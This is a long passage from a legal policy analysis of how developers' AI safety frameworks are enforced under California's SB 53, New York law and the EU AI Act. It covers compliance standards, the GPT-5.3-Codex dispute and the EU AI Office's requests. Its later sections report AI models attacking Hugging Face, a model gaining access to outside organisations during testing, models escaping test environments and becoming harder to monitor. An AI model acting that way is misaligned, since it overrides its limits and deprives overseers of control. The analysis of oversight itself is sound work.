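The table uses the earlier cost model and its figures, and assumes that private plaintiffs win as often as the Attorney General. The costs shown leave out the $10 million yearly benefit of precise wording. Every row includes the Attorney General's own suits for a $1 million penalty. The figures for private suits are illustrative.

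| Design | Assumed private suits | Yearly cost of precise wording compared with vague |
|---|---|---|
| No private suit | None | $42,000 more |
| Injunction only, for a breach or for vagueness | 40% chance of a suit over a breach; 10% chance of an order over vague wording; each order costs the developer $5 million | $178,000 less |
| Damages for breach | 40% chance of a suit; award of $500 million | $28 million more |
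| Penalty suit after the Attorney General declines | Private plaintiffs pursue 40% of the breaches that the Attorney General passes over | $81,000 more |

Barring private suits helps keep frameworks detailed, because developers can rely on the Attorney General's offers of leniency. But if the Attorney General's office accepts vague frameworks or has no lawyers available, outsiders can do little except complain.

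A lawmaker could allow private parties to seek only an injunction ordering a developer to rewrite a vague clause, and leave most breach cases to the Attorney General, who can issue subpoenas. Outsiders are better suited to challenging a framework's text, which they can read, than the developer's conduct, which they rarely see. Without damages, they would also have less reason to sue in the hope of a quick settlement.

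Private suits make precise wording cheaper only if plaintiffs can sue over vague clauses as well as breaches. If they could sue only over breaches, the precise clause in the table would cost $322,000 more than the vague one instead of $178,000 less. The result also depends on what courts can order. Suppose a court that found a breach could stop sales of a new model for a week, at the $65 million cost estimated earlier, while an order to rewrite a vague clause still cost $5 million. The precise clause would then cost about $3.2 million more than the vague one.

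The main objections are that lawsuits are slow and expensive. A court order that comes after a release can't undo it, and few watchdog groups can afford four years of litigation for no financial return. Lawmakers could set short deadlines and award legal fees to successful plaintiffs, as SB 53 already allows for whistleblowers. They would also have to specify what the formal notice must contain, or plaintiffs could spend years arguing about it, as in France.

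A right to damages compensates injured people and attracts lawyers who will work for a share of the award. It could also make the developer pay for far more of the harm than a $1 million penalty does. But most framework breaches injure nobody. A skipped biological-weapons test may cause no loss for years and then contribute to a catastrophe that no company could pay for.

Large damages for the breach itself would also be the surest way to make developers remove precise commitments from their frameworks. Damages for actual harm discourage precision much less, because they depend on whether the developer behaved reasonably, and vague wording is a poor defence on that question. Lawmakers could protect precise commitments further by barring plaintiffs from using a framework to prove negligence. Federal courts already apply a similar rule to repairs made after an accident, partly so that fear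 of lawsuits doesn't discourage the repairs. But such a rule for frameworks would deprive injured people of some of their best evidence.

**Suit after the Attorney General declines.** A private party sends its evidence to the Attorney General and can sue for the civil penalty only if the office doesn't act within a set period. The federal False Claims Act works roughly this way for fraud against the government, and it lets a successful private plaintiff keep part of the money recovered. Private suits help a busy office with enforcement and show the public which cases it turned down.

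California's Proposition 65 shows a risk of letting private parties sue. It requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects, and private parties can sue after 60 days' notice if no public prosecutor has taken the case. Private suits made businesses fear a missing warning much more than an uninformative one, so many posted warnings almost everywhere, often without naming a chemical. The state later required many warnings to name at least one chemical.

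An Attorney General may also decline a case for good reason, perhaps because the developer reported a trivial breach and fixed it. If a private plaintiff could still sue, developers would stop trusting offers of leniency and have less reason to report their own mistakes. The law could let the Attorney General block the private suit by publishing a finding that the developer had carried out the original promise.

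## Choosing the standard by which a court judges a breach

Whoever brings a case, the court must decide how far a developer can depart from its framework before breaking the law. It could hold the developer to the exact words, ask whether the developer acted reasonably, or excuse a developer that honestly tried to comply. Neither state legislature clearly chose between these standards. Each standard gives a developer's lawyer a different reason to prefer one wording to another.

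### Breaking a framework and misdescribing it

Under both state laws, a developer that skips the promised 300 hours of attack testing by outsiders and then claims to have followed its framework commits two violations. The good-faith exception can excuse only the false claim.

The California Legislature made an exception for statements that are both honest and reasonable, but limited it to subdivision (e), which bans materially false or misleading statements. The duty to comply with the framework is in subdivision (a), which has no exception. The New York State Senate used the same structure. A sincere but careless claim can still be a violation because honesty alone doesn't qualify a statement for the exception.

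The drafting history supports the same reading. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes that had narrowed SB 53 by September 2025. It described the exception as a limit on the ban on false statements and listed no similar change to the duty to comply.

Suppose the outside team spends 290 hours on the safeguards, but a faulty log shows 300 and the developer announces that it kept its promise. The announcement is lawful if the developer reasonably relied on the log. The missing ten hours are still a failure to comply, at least under the statute's wording.

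### Arguments for more leeway

A developer's lawyers would probably ask the court to overlook the ten hours as immaterial. California's Civil Code has a general maxim that the law disregards trifles. But legislators wrote "materially" into the ban on false statements and "material" into the rule on publishing framework changes, and used neither word in the duty to comply. Courts often treat such a difference in wording as deliberate.

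Substantial compliance is a stronger argument. California courts sometimes accept conduct that misses a statute's exact requirements but achieves everything essential to its purpose. A developer whose outside team found nothing in 290 hours has arguably done that, but one that relied on forty hours of attacks by its own staff has not, because it had promised an independent check.

The Attorney General could answer that legislators already dealt with small breaches by tying the penalty to severity, so a court can find a violation and order a token sum. But the finding would still hurt the developer, because customers and investors would hear about it. In New York, it could also count as a first violation, which triples the maximum penalty for the next one.

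New York developers can also cite the act's findings as a hint of a reasonableness standard, since they mention developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. But a finding explains why legislators passed a law and doesn't create an exception to it. This one also concerns how developers build and release models, not whether they follow their frameworks.

If the framework is ambiguous, the court has to decide whose reading prevails. In contract law, when other rules of interpretation don't settle the meaning, California courts resolve the uncertainty against the party that caused it. A framework isn't a contract, but the reason for the rule still applies because the developer chose the wording. The developer would cite the tradition of reading penalty statutes narrowly so that people have fair warning of what the law forbids. That argument is less persuasive when the defendant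 wrote the unclear passage.

If a court accepted the developer's own reading of its framework, it would in theory reward vague writing. American legal scholars made the same objection to *Auer* deference, under which federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous regulations. Daniel Walters tested the objection in 2019 on federal rules published between 1982 and 2016, and found no measurable sign that the doctrine had made them vaguer. This is only mildly reassuring for AI frameworks, because a developer might escape a penalty by writing vaguely, an incentive that agencies don't have.

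### The sample clauses under three standards

Under literal compliance, any difference between the framework's words and the developer's conduct is a breach. Under reasonable compliance, a departure is a breach only if a reasonable developer in the same position would not have made it. Under good-faith compliance, the developer is liable only if it did not honestly believe it was keeping its promise.

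The table shows how these standards apply to the three biological-weapons clauses after a model scores 64%. The developer files the score on time in every row except the one about late filing.

| Conduct | Clause | Literal | Reasonable | Good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff attack the safeguards for only 40 hours, to keep a launch date | Precise | Breach | Breach | Breach if managers knew of the 300-hour promise |
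| Same | Vague | Unclear | Depends on expert evidence about what was proportionate | No breach if managers honestly thought 40 hours was enough |
| Same | Weak | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| An outside team finds nothing in 290 hours, which a faulty log records as 300 | Precise | Breach | Probably no breach | No breach |
| Same | Vague or weak | Probably no breach | Probably no breach | No breach |
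| A clerk accidentally files the score five days late | Weak | Breach | No breach if the filing system was sound | No breach |
| **Wording a careful lawyer would choose** | | Weak, or precise with a margin | Precise, with stated exceptions | Vague |

A lawyer who expects a court to read a framework literally will keep its commitments precise but weaken them to leave a margin for mistakes. For example, a developer that plans 300 hours of testing might promise only 200, so that a lost log or a sick tester doesn't put it in breach.

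A standard of reasonable compliance makes the precise clause more attractive, because a court will forgive the ten missing hours. The vague clause no longer gives the company much protection, because experts can testify that 40 hours was far too few. Those experts would need a benchmark, and ordinary industry practice would set a low one. In the scoring by Stelling and colleagues, even a company that adopted the best practice found in any framework would score only 54%, three times the median. American negligence law allows a stricter approach, since a court can decide that a whole industry has been careless.

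Vague wording gives the most protection under a good-faith compliance standard. It is very hard to prove that a manager didn't honestly consider 40 hours "proportionate", but a manager who promised 300 hours and signed a log showing 40 has little defense. The standard also rewards managers who avoid reading the framework or the log.

The earlier cost model can show how large these effects are. Its chances of proving a breach, 0.9 for the precise clause and 0.2 for the vague one, fit a literal standard. Suppose the chances are 0.7 for the precise clause and 0.4 for the vague one under reasonable compliance, and 0.4 and 0.05 under good-faith compliance.

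| | Literal | Reasonable | Good faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of precise wording compared with vague, at a $1.5 billion penalty | $63 million | $27 million | $31.5 million |
| Chance of a penalty for vagueness above which precise wording is cheaper | 3.5% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Chance that a developer pays if it skips the test under the precise clause | 27% | 21% | 12% |
| Penalty that makes a $65 million delay worth accepting | $240 million | $310 million | $540 million |

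The second row includes the $10 million yearly benefit of precision assumed earlier. On these guesses, moving from literal to reasonable compliance cuts the extra cost of precise wording by more than half and reduces deterrence by about a fifth. Good-faith compliance reduces deterrence by more than half and helps precise wording less than reasonable compliance does.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

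An argument about what a framework's words meant began five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with a safety report dated 5 February 2026. It was the first model that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was a precaution. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests.

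OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table listing the risks and safeguards that go with a High rating. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. Misalignment here means a model working against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. In that column, the requirement does not depend on how long the model can work on its own.

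That condition appears in the risk column, where OpenAI wrote that a model able to bypass its technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to track other risks. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project alleged that the High rating triggered the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan reported the allegation on 10 February, along with the group's argument that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It also said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests or in the judgment of internal experts, including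 its Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI had also raised the issue itself in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it could suggest a High rating alone triggers the safeguards. The company said it meant the safeguards to apply only when a High rating is combined with long-range autonomy, and promised to make this more explicit in later versions.

OpenAI has a reasonable textual argument. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard arguably addresses a risk in the column beside it, and the misalignment risk depends on autonomy. In a separate table, the row for long-range autonomy requires a misalignment safeguards report for models rated High or Critical. A reader could take the row's heading as a condition, but the requirement itself mentions only the rating, so the watchdog can cite the same row.

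The case against OpenAI is stronger on the facts. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It also wrote that its monitoring of internal use came too late to prevent harm in the way a Safeguards Report would require. The card describes the model making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after "tens of hours of analysis" by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Government experts were running the tests, so this progress doesn't prove autonomy. Still, when OpenAI was uncertain about the model's hacking ability, it assumed the ability was there, and it did not do the same for autonomy.

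Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI could have updated its framework before the release. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler also found the language clear. Her article gives the Midas Project's side of the dispute.

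The three standards would send a court to different evidence:

- Under literal compliance, the case would depend mostly on the two columns, on whether OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale, and on whether its safeguards met the High standard.
- Under reasonable compliance, experts would argue about whether a careful developer could rely on proxy tests when it had no direct measure of autonomy.
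- Under good-faith compliance, the important evidence would be internal messages showing how staff read the clause before the release. An outsider could not see these, and the approval of the Safety Advisory Group would help OpenAI.

The system card could raise a separate question about false statements, because its introduction states that the High rating activates "the associated safeguards". OpenAI could answer that the same document discloses the monitoring gap, and that the good-faith exception covers any misleading impression.

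A representative of the California Attorney General told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety, but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### Later disputes over the same documents

The July attack on Hugging Face revived the argument. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Experts also asked whether the models had reached "Critical", the framework's top rating, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. Johnston thought a plain reading suggested they had, but he conceded that one definition requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack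 qualified.

OpenAI's promise to halt development is also easier to keep than it sounds. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would let OpenAI resume development once it had described the safeguards, before it had built them.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations. It told Fortune that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the new document explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements. This left doubt about which document the law enforced, because a court could treat the Preparedness Framework as part of the legal framework or as a voluntary policy.

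The Midas Project's September complaint concerned a more precise commitment in the new document. Forlini reports that OpenAI promised to assess each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and to give it a risk tier from one to three for each category. None of the safety reports for its next three major releases contained those tiers. OpenAI had published assessments under the Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, these do not cover loss of control.

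This complaint is harder to answer than the one in February. If OpenAI never assigned a tier for loss of control, it did not do what it promised in its framework. If it did assign one, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the results. OpenAI would need to show that its existing reports met both duties. It says it is confident it complies.

Even a promise with an exact threshold may not make clear which models it covers. Gallagher describes xAI's August 2025 rule against deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. A week later, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the threshold did not apply to such models. Google had promised new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a test where the underlying model had scored 31.1%. Google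 first replied that the older model's evaluations still applied, then added that it had run more. A drafter who wants an enforceable clause should therefore specify which models and uses the clause covers as carefully as the threshold.

California's November suit against OpenAI is unlikely to settle how courts should read SB 53. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Under the state's unfair competition law, a statement that is likely to deceive the public can be unlawful even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone. That law has no good-faith exception like SB 53's, so it may be the easier route for a prosecutor.

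### Chemical plants and their own procedures

US regulators have punished companies for decades for breaking rules that the companies themselves wrote. Since 1992, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required plants that handle large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals to develop and implement written operating procedures. In these procedures, each plant sets its own operating limits and the steps for correcting a deviation. If a procedure tells operators to shut down at a certain pressure and they keep running, OSHA can cite the employer for failing to implement it, even if another plant lawfully set a higher limit.

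OSHA must prove more than a literal breach to penalize an employer. It has to show that the employer knew of the violation or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. Departures with no direct or immediate relationship to safety are "de minimis" and carry no penalty.

Employers also have a defence called unpreventable employee misconduct. The employer must prove that it had a work rule against the conduct, taught the rule to its staff, checked whether they followed it, and enforced it when they didn't. Clear internal rules therefore have legal value, because an employer with no rule cannot use the defence. An AI developer with a similar defence could escape liability if one engineer falsified the testing log, but not if a manager ordered the early release.

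Employers complained for years that OSHA could use their voluntary safety audits as evidence against them, which discouraged them from looking for problems. In 2000, OSHA responded with a policy of not routinely asking for these audits at the start of an inspection. It also promised not to cite a problem the employer had found and properly corrected before the inspection began. The policy does not cover audits the law requires, including the compliance audits chemical plants must carry out every three years.

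### Investment advisers and their compliance manuals

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires investment advisers to adopt and implement written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent violations of the Investment Advisers Act. It can penalise an adviser for ignoring its own policies even when no client has lost money. In 2020, the asset manager Ares paid $1 million to settle charges that it had failed to enforce its policies against misusing inside information, although the SEC did not accuse it of insider trading. Carelessness is enough for a violation, so an adviser can't defend itself just by showing that it meant well.

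A 2015 case led to a clear complaint that this kind of enforcement discourages strict rules. SFX, a firm that managed money for athletes and entertainers, had a manual that required a review of cash flows in client accounts. The review wasn't done properly, and the firm's president stole about $670,000 from clients. The SEC penalised the firm and fined its chief compliance officer $25,000.

SEC commissioner Daniel Gallagher dissented, warning that such cases would teach compliance officers to write less comprehensive policies with fewer specific duties, so that less could be held against them later. Commissioner Luis Aguilar replied that the agency brought few cases against people who worked only in compliance. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said the agency did not aim to target compliance professionals but had to act on significant misconduct or failures.

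Neither reply really answers Gallagher's point about wording, since even rare cases could influence how a cautious lawyer words a manual. But he offered no evidence that manuals had become thinner. The SEC has a better answer in the rule itself, which requires policies to be reasonably designed. In 2017, its examiners listed policies that firms did not follow and manuals that firms had not tailored to their business among the most common problems they found. An adviser that deletes a strict procedure may therefore face an objection that its policies are no longer reasonably designed, whereas a Californian AI developer would face no comparable test of adequacy.

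### Combining the standards

A lawmaker could have courts enforce exact commitments literally, but allow a defence like the one in workplace safety law. The developer would have to show that it had a working system for keeping the commitment, did not deliberately depart from the commitment, and promptly disclosed and corrected the departure. For vague commitments, the court would ask what a reasonable developer would have done and resolve any ambiguity against the developer that wrote them.

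Suppose the defence excuses half of the otherwise punishable departures from the precise clause, so that the chance of proving a breach falls from 0.9 to 0.45. If the chance under the vague clause is 0.4, precise wording adds $4.5 million a year to the developer's expected cost at the $1.5 billion penalty. That is less than the assumed $10 million benefit, so the developer keeps the precise clause even if nobody punishes vagueness. The defence does not cover a manager who deliberately releases the model after 40 hours, so the company still faces a 27% chance of paying the penalty in that case.

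## Having a supervisor review the framework: the EU AI Office

A court that applies one of these standards examines a framework only after someone alleges a breach. The EU's AI Office can object to the framework itself, before the provider has broken a promise or released a model. The AI Act requires providers to control systemic risk, and a framework too vague to show how a provider will do this is evidence that the provider isn't complying.

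### From the legal duty to the EU court

Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Article 55(2) lets the provider rely on a code of practice to show that it complies. However, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues helped to draft, acknowledges that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

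A signatory sends the AI Office a framework, which describes how it manages risk across all its models, and Model Reports, which each apply that method to a particular model. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists the numbered requirements, called measures, in full. Under Measure 1.1, the company must approve its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Measure 1.4 then gives it five business days to send the Office an unredacted copy, so the Office should have the text about a week before release.

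Under Measure 7.7, a provider can send the Office its Model Report as late as release day. It can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The Office doesn't have to approve either document before the release.

The Office usually starts with "technical compliance dialogues", informal talks with a provider about how it assesses and reduces risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) describes them as "a first tool of choice". In one, the Office's staff could ask what "proportionate safeguards" means in the vague biological-weapons clause, and the provider could agree to rewrite the clause.

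If talking to the provider isn't enough, Article 91 lets the Commission formally request documents and information. A provider can be fined just for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. So a company that described its 40 hours of in-house testing as "extensive external testing" in its answer could be fined even if its framework never promised any testing.

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself when the documents are insufficient or when the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts, issues an alert about a systemic risk (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026, are in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand the source code, the model's weights and every level of access that the provider's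 employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Evaluators could therefore rerun the 200-question test and check whether the model scored 64%.

Article 93 lets the Commission require measures, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. As adopted in 2024, the article's general power to order compliance covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after a model evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It has no obvious power simply to order a provider to rewrite a vague clause.

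A provider can offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and Article 93(3) lets the Commission make them legally binding and close the matter. For example, a provider might replace a promise of "proportionate safeguards" with a commitment to 300 hours of attack testing by outsiders. Once that commitment was binding, the provider could no longer drop the number by editing its framework, because the Commission can reopen the case if the provider breaks it.

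The Commission's last step is a fine under Article 101, which requires an intentional or negligent infringement. This requirement is closest to the reasonable-compliance standard in the previous section, since a provider that took proper care has a defence. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

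A provider can challenge the fine in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. These courts usually give the Commission some leeway on complex technical judgments but check its facts and reasoning closely. A provider fined for a vague framework would probably argue that the law itself was too vague to justify a punishment. The fine in France's duty of vigilance law was struck down on that ground, but no EU court has yet considered the argument under the AI Act.

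### What the Code requires of the wording

Measure 4.1 contains the strictest demand on wording. It applies in full to four kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For each risk, the provider must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the current model's abilities, so that the framework covers a more dangerous model before it exists. The provider must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, the provider may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

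Other parts of the framework can be much less exact. Measure 1.1 requires only a "high-level description" of the mitigations the provider would need at each tier. The table applies these requirements to the three sample clauses and two new variations.

| Clause | Likely result under the Code |
|---|---|
| Precise: a score of 60% triggers 300 hours of outside attacks before release | Meets the requirement for a measurable tier, but the Office could ask why 60% is safe |
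| Vague: "proportionate safeguards" if a model "significantly increases risk" | Fails, because nobody can measure the trigger |
| Weak: run the test and file the score within 90 days after release | Fails, because the score has no effect on the release |
| Lenient: the precise clause with a threshold of 95% | Measurable, so the result depends on the provider's justification |
| Half precise: a score of 60% triggers outside attacks, with no number of hours | Probably passes |

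The main gap, shown in the last row, is that a provider has to be exact about when a model becomes dangerous but can be fairly general about what it will do then. If it promised only "outside attacks" and its contractors spent 40 hours on them, the Office couldn't show that it had missed a numerical commitment. The Office would have to argue that the safeguards fell short of Measure 5.1, which requires them to be "sufficiently robust".

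The missing detail should appear later, in the Model Report. Measure 7.3 requires the provider to describe how it ran its evaluations, their results and the resources it gave the evaluators, so the Office would learn about the 40 hours. But the provider reports this work after doing it, so the report can't guide the safety team beforehand as a precise commitment would.

Measure 1.3 requires the provider to review its framework at least once a year after release, or sooner if something undermines the framework. The provider must assess whether the framework is adequate and list every time it failed to follow the framework, with reasons. California law has no equivalent requirement. Measure 1.4 does not require the provider to send this assessment to the Office, so staff have to ask for it.

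METR (2025) has drafted a sample framework that marks which clauses come from the Code's specific list and which come from its broader requirement for a high-level description. A lawyer can use these marks to see where the Code leaves the least room for general language.

### Where providers keep discretion

Providers still choose how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that fixing the criteria in advance at least stops a provider from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. The Office can reject a poor justification for a 95% threshold, but the Code contains no number to enforce instead.

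According to LexisNexis (2025), the March 2025 draft removed key performance indicators from earlier drafts and gave providers more room in how they achieved the Code's aims. The final version relies heavily on the word "appropriate", which seems similar to the vague language that researchers have criticised in company frameworks, but a glossary narrows it to what is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The Code also requires frameworks to be "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond the best practices that providers already accept.

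That definition lets the Office use one company's precise clause to criticise another's vague one. If a rival has published a measurable threshold for loss of control, a provider will find it harder to argue that measurement is impossible. The definition also gives companies a reason to avoid ambitious clauses, since one could raise the standard for the whole industry, including the company that wrote it.

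Measure 3.4 also allows a provider to describe its risk estimates in words such as "moderate", so a framework could combine a measurable tier with a loosely worded judgment about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code directs readers to interpret all its measures in light of their purpose, so a provider would struggle to defend a clause that satisfied the text but did nothing to control the risk.

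### Why early review changes the incentive

In the cost model, r is the chance of a penalty for vagueness. It is close to zero in California, but higher in the EU because the AI Office can find a clause inadequate before any breach.

Signing the Code also affects the size of any fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take a provider's commitments under a code of practice into account. The Commission's guidelines treat them as a possible reason to reduce the fine. A provider seeking a reduction has to show what it did to keep its commitments. It can produce a test score and a log of 300 hours if its framework uses the precise biological-weapons clause, but under the vague clause it can only argue that its work was proportionate.

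The threat of a fine is weaker if the Office rarely does more than talk with developers. Suppose there is a 90% chance that staff read a vague clause closely, a 50% chance that they find it inadequate if they do, and a 5% chance that such a finding leads to a fine. The yearly chance of a fine is then 2.25%, below the 3.5% that made precise wording cheaper in the earlier example. If 10% of such findings led to a fine, the yearly chance would be 4.5%, and the developer would choose the precise clause.

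At 2.25%, the expected penalty for vagueness is about $19 million too low to change the developer's choice, but smaller costs can make up the difference. If a week's delay costs $65 million, as assumed earlier, a 30% chance that the Office's questions delay a release by a week would add $19.5 million.

### Signatories, xAI and Meta

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

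For framework wording, xAI is in the same position as the full signatories. It needs measurable tiers and must send the Office its framework and Model Reports. The only difference is that xAI has to find its own way of complying with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

xAI's rule against deploying a model that lies more than half the time on the MASK test shows why precision alone may not satisfy the Code. The test measures a tendency to lie, whereas Measure 4.1 requires tiers based on capabilities and allows tendencies only as an addition. A framework that relied on this threshold alone for loss of control would be exact and still inadequate.

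Meta has the same duties under Article 55 but has not promised to meet them through a framework with measurable tiers. The Act requires a provider that complies another way to show that its method is adequate, and the Commission's guidelines suggest comparing that method with the Code. Meta therefore has more freedom over its wording, but if it used the vague clause, the Office could still ask how it determines when a model is too dangerous to release.

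The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send non-signatories more requests for more detailed information, according to Christoph. A company with good internal records might accept those requests to avoid the Code's wording rules. A company whose staff also work from vague instructions would have more to fear from detailed questions.

A model's release date can matter as much as whether its provider signed. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Office may therefore have to wait before it can act on an older model, whoever made it.

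### The AI Office's record since August 2026

The Office began with information requests, sending the first formal ones on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as "very cooperative".

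In September, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed that the Commission had sent AI providers requests about security, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some providers didn't receive one because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A company can therefore avoid a formal request, at least for a while, by cooperating informally.

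The summer's hacks made the Commission more forceful. Besides the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said providers had to get their models under control and named recall as an option in extreme cases. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission.

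*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. This is the clearest public sign that the Office will move beyond dialogue when it wants more detail. In November, it asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, how those incidents had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

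On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act may not cover such a case, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test environment. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

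The Code is broader than the Act here, since its signatories agreed to manage risk throughout a model's development, including before release. But the Commission can fine a provider only for violating the Act. If the research exemption applies, a signatory could break a precise promise about internal testing without risking a fine.

As of early December, the Commission had not announced any fine under these rules or any finding that a framework was too vague. The questions that have become public are about incidents, security and monitoring. They don't show whether the Office would object to the vague biological-weapons clause if there had been no incident.

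### Why the Office might accept vague frameworks

The dialogues are private, so outsiders can't tell whether the Office has objected to vague clauses or persuaded any providers to rewrite them. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and encourages frank answers, but if the Office tells one provider that "significantly increases risk" is too vague, other providers can't learn from that.

The Office has few people for the job. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission wants 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. The Code's drafters had recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

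The Office will also have more work, because a law adopted in July 2026 put it in charge of AI systems built into very large online platforms and many systems that companies build on their own models (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

Even so, a staff shortage is a weak excuse for missing a vague clause. The drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 providers, so the current safety team would have about 2.5 to 8 people per provider. A reviewer can read a framework in days and easily see that the vague clause has no threshold, but checking whether a 60% threshold is safe requires specialists and access to the model. A small office may therefore be better at detecting vague commitments than weak ones, and providers could respond by writing exact thresholds that their models are unlikely to reach.

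Verifying what providers report is even harder. Several civil society groups warned in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Measure 9.3 gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved.

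The Office has some help learning what companies leave out. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool for people who work with model providers to report violations. An engineer could use it to send the Office a testing log that contradicts the Model Report. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel.

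The Office has a more serious reason to tolerate vague wording because it depends on providers' cooperation for early warnings and technical explanations. Signing is optional, as Meta's refusal shows, and if the Office pressed every signatory for exact thresholds, some might withdraw and answer the longer questionnaires that Meta faces instead. Political pressure is another reason for leniency. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that Europe would pay "a very big price".

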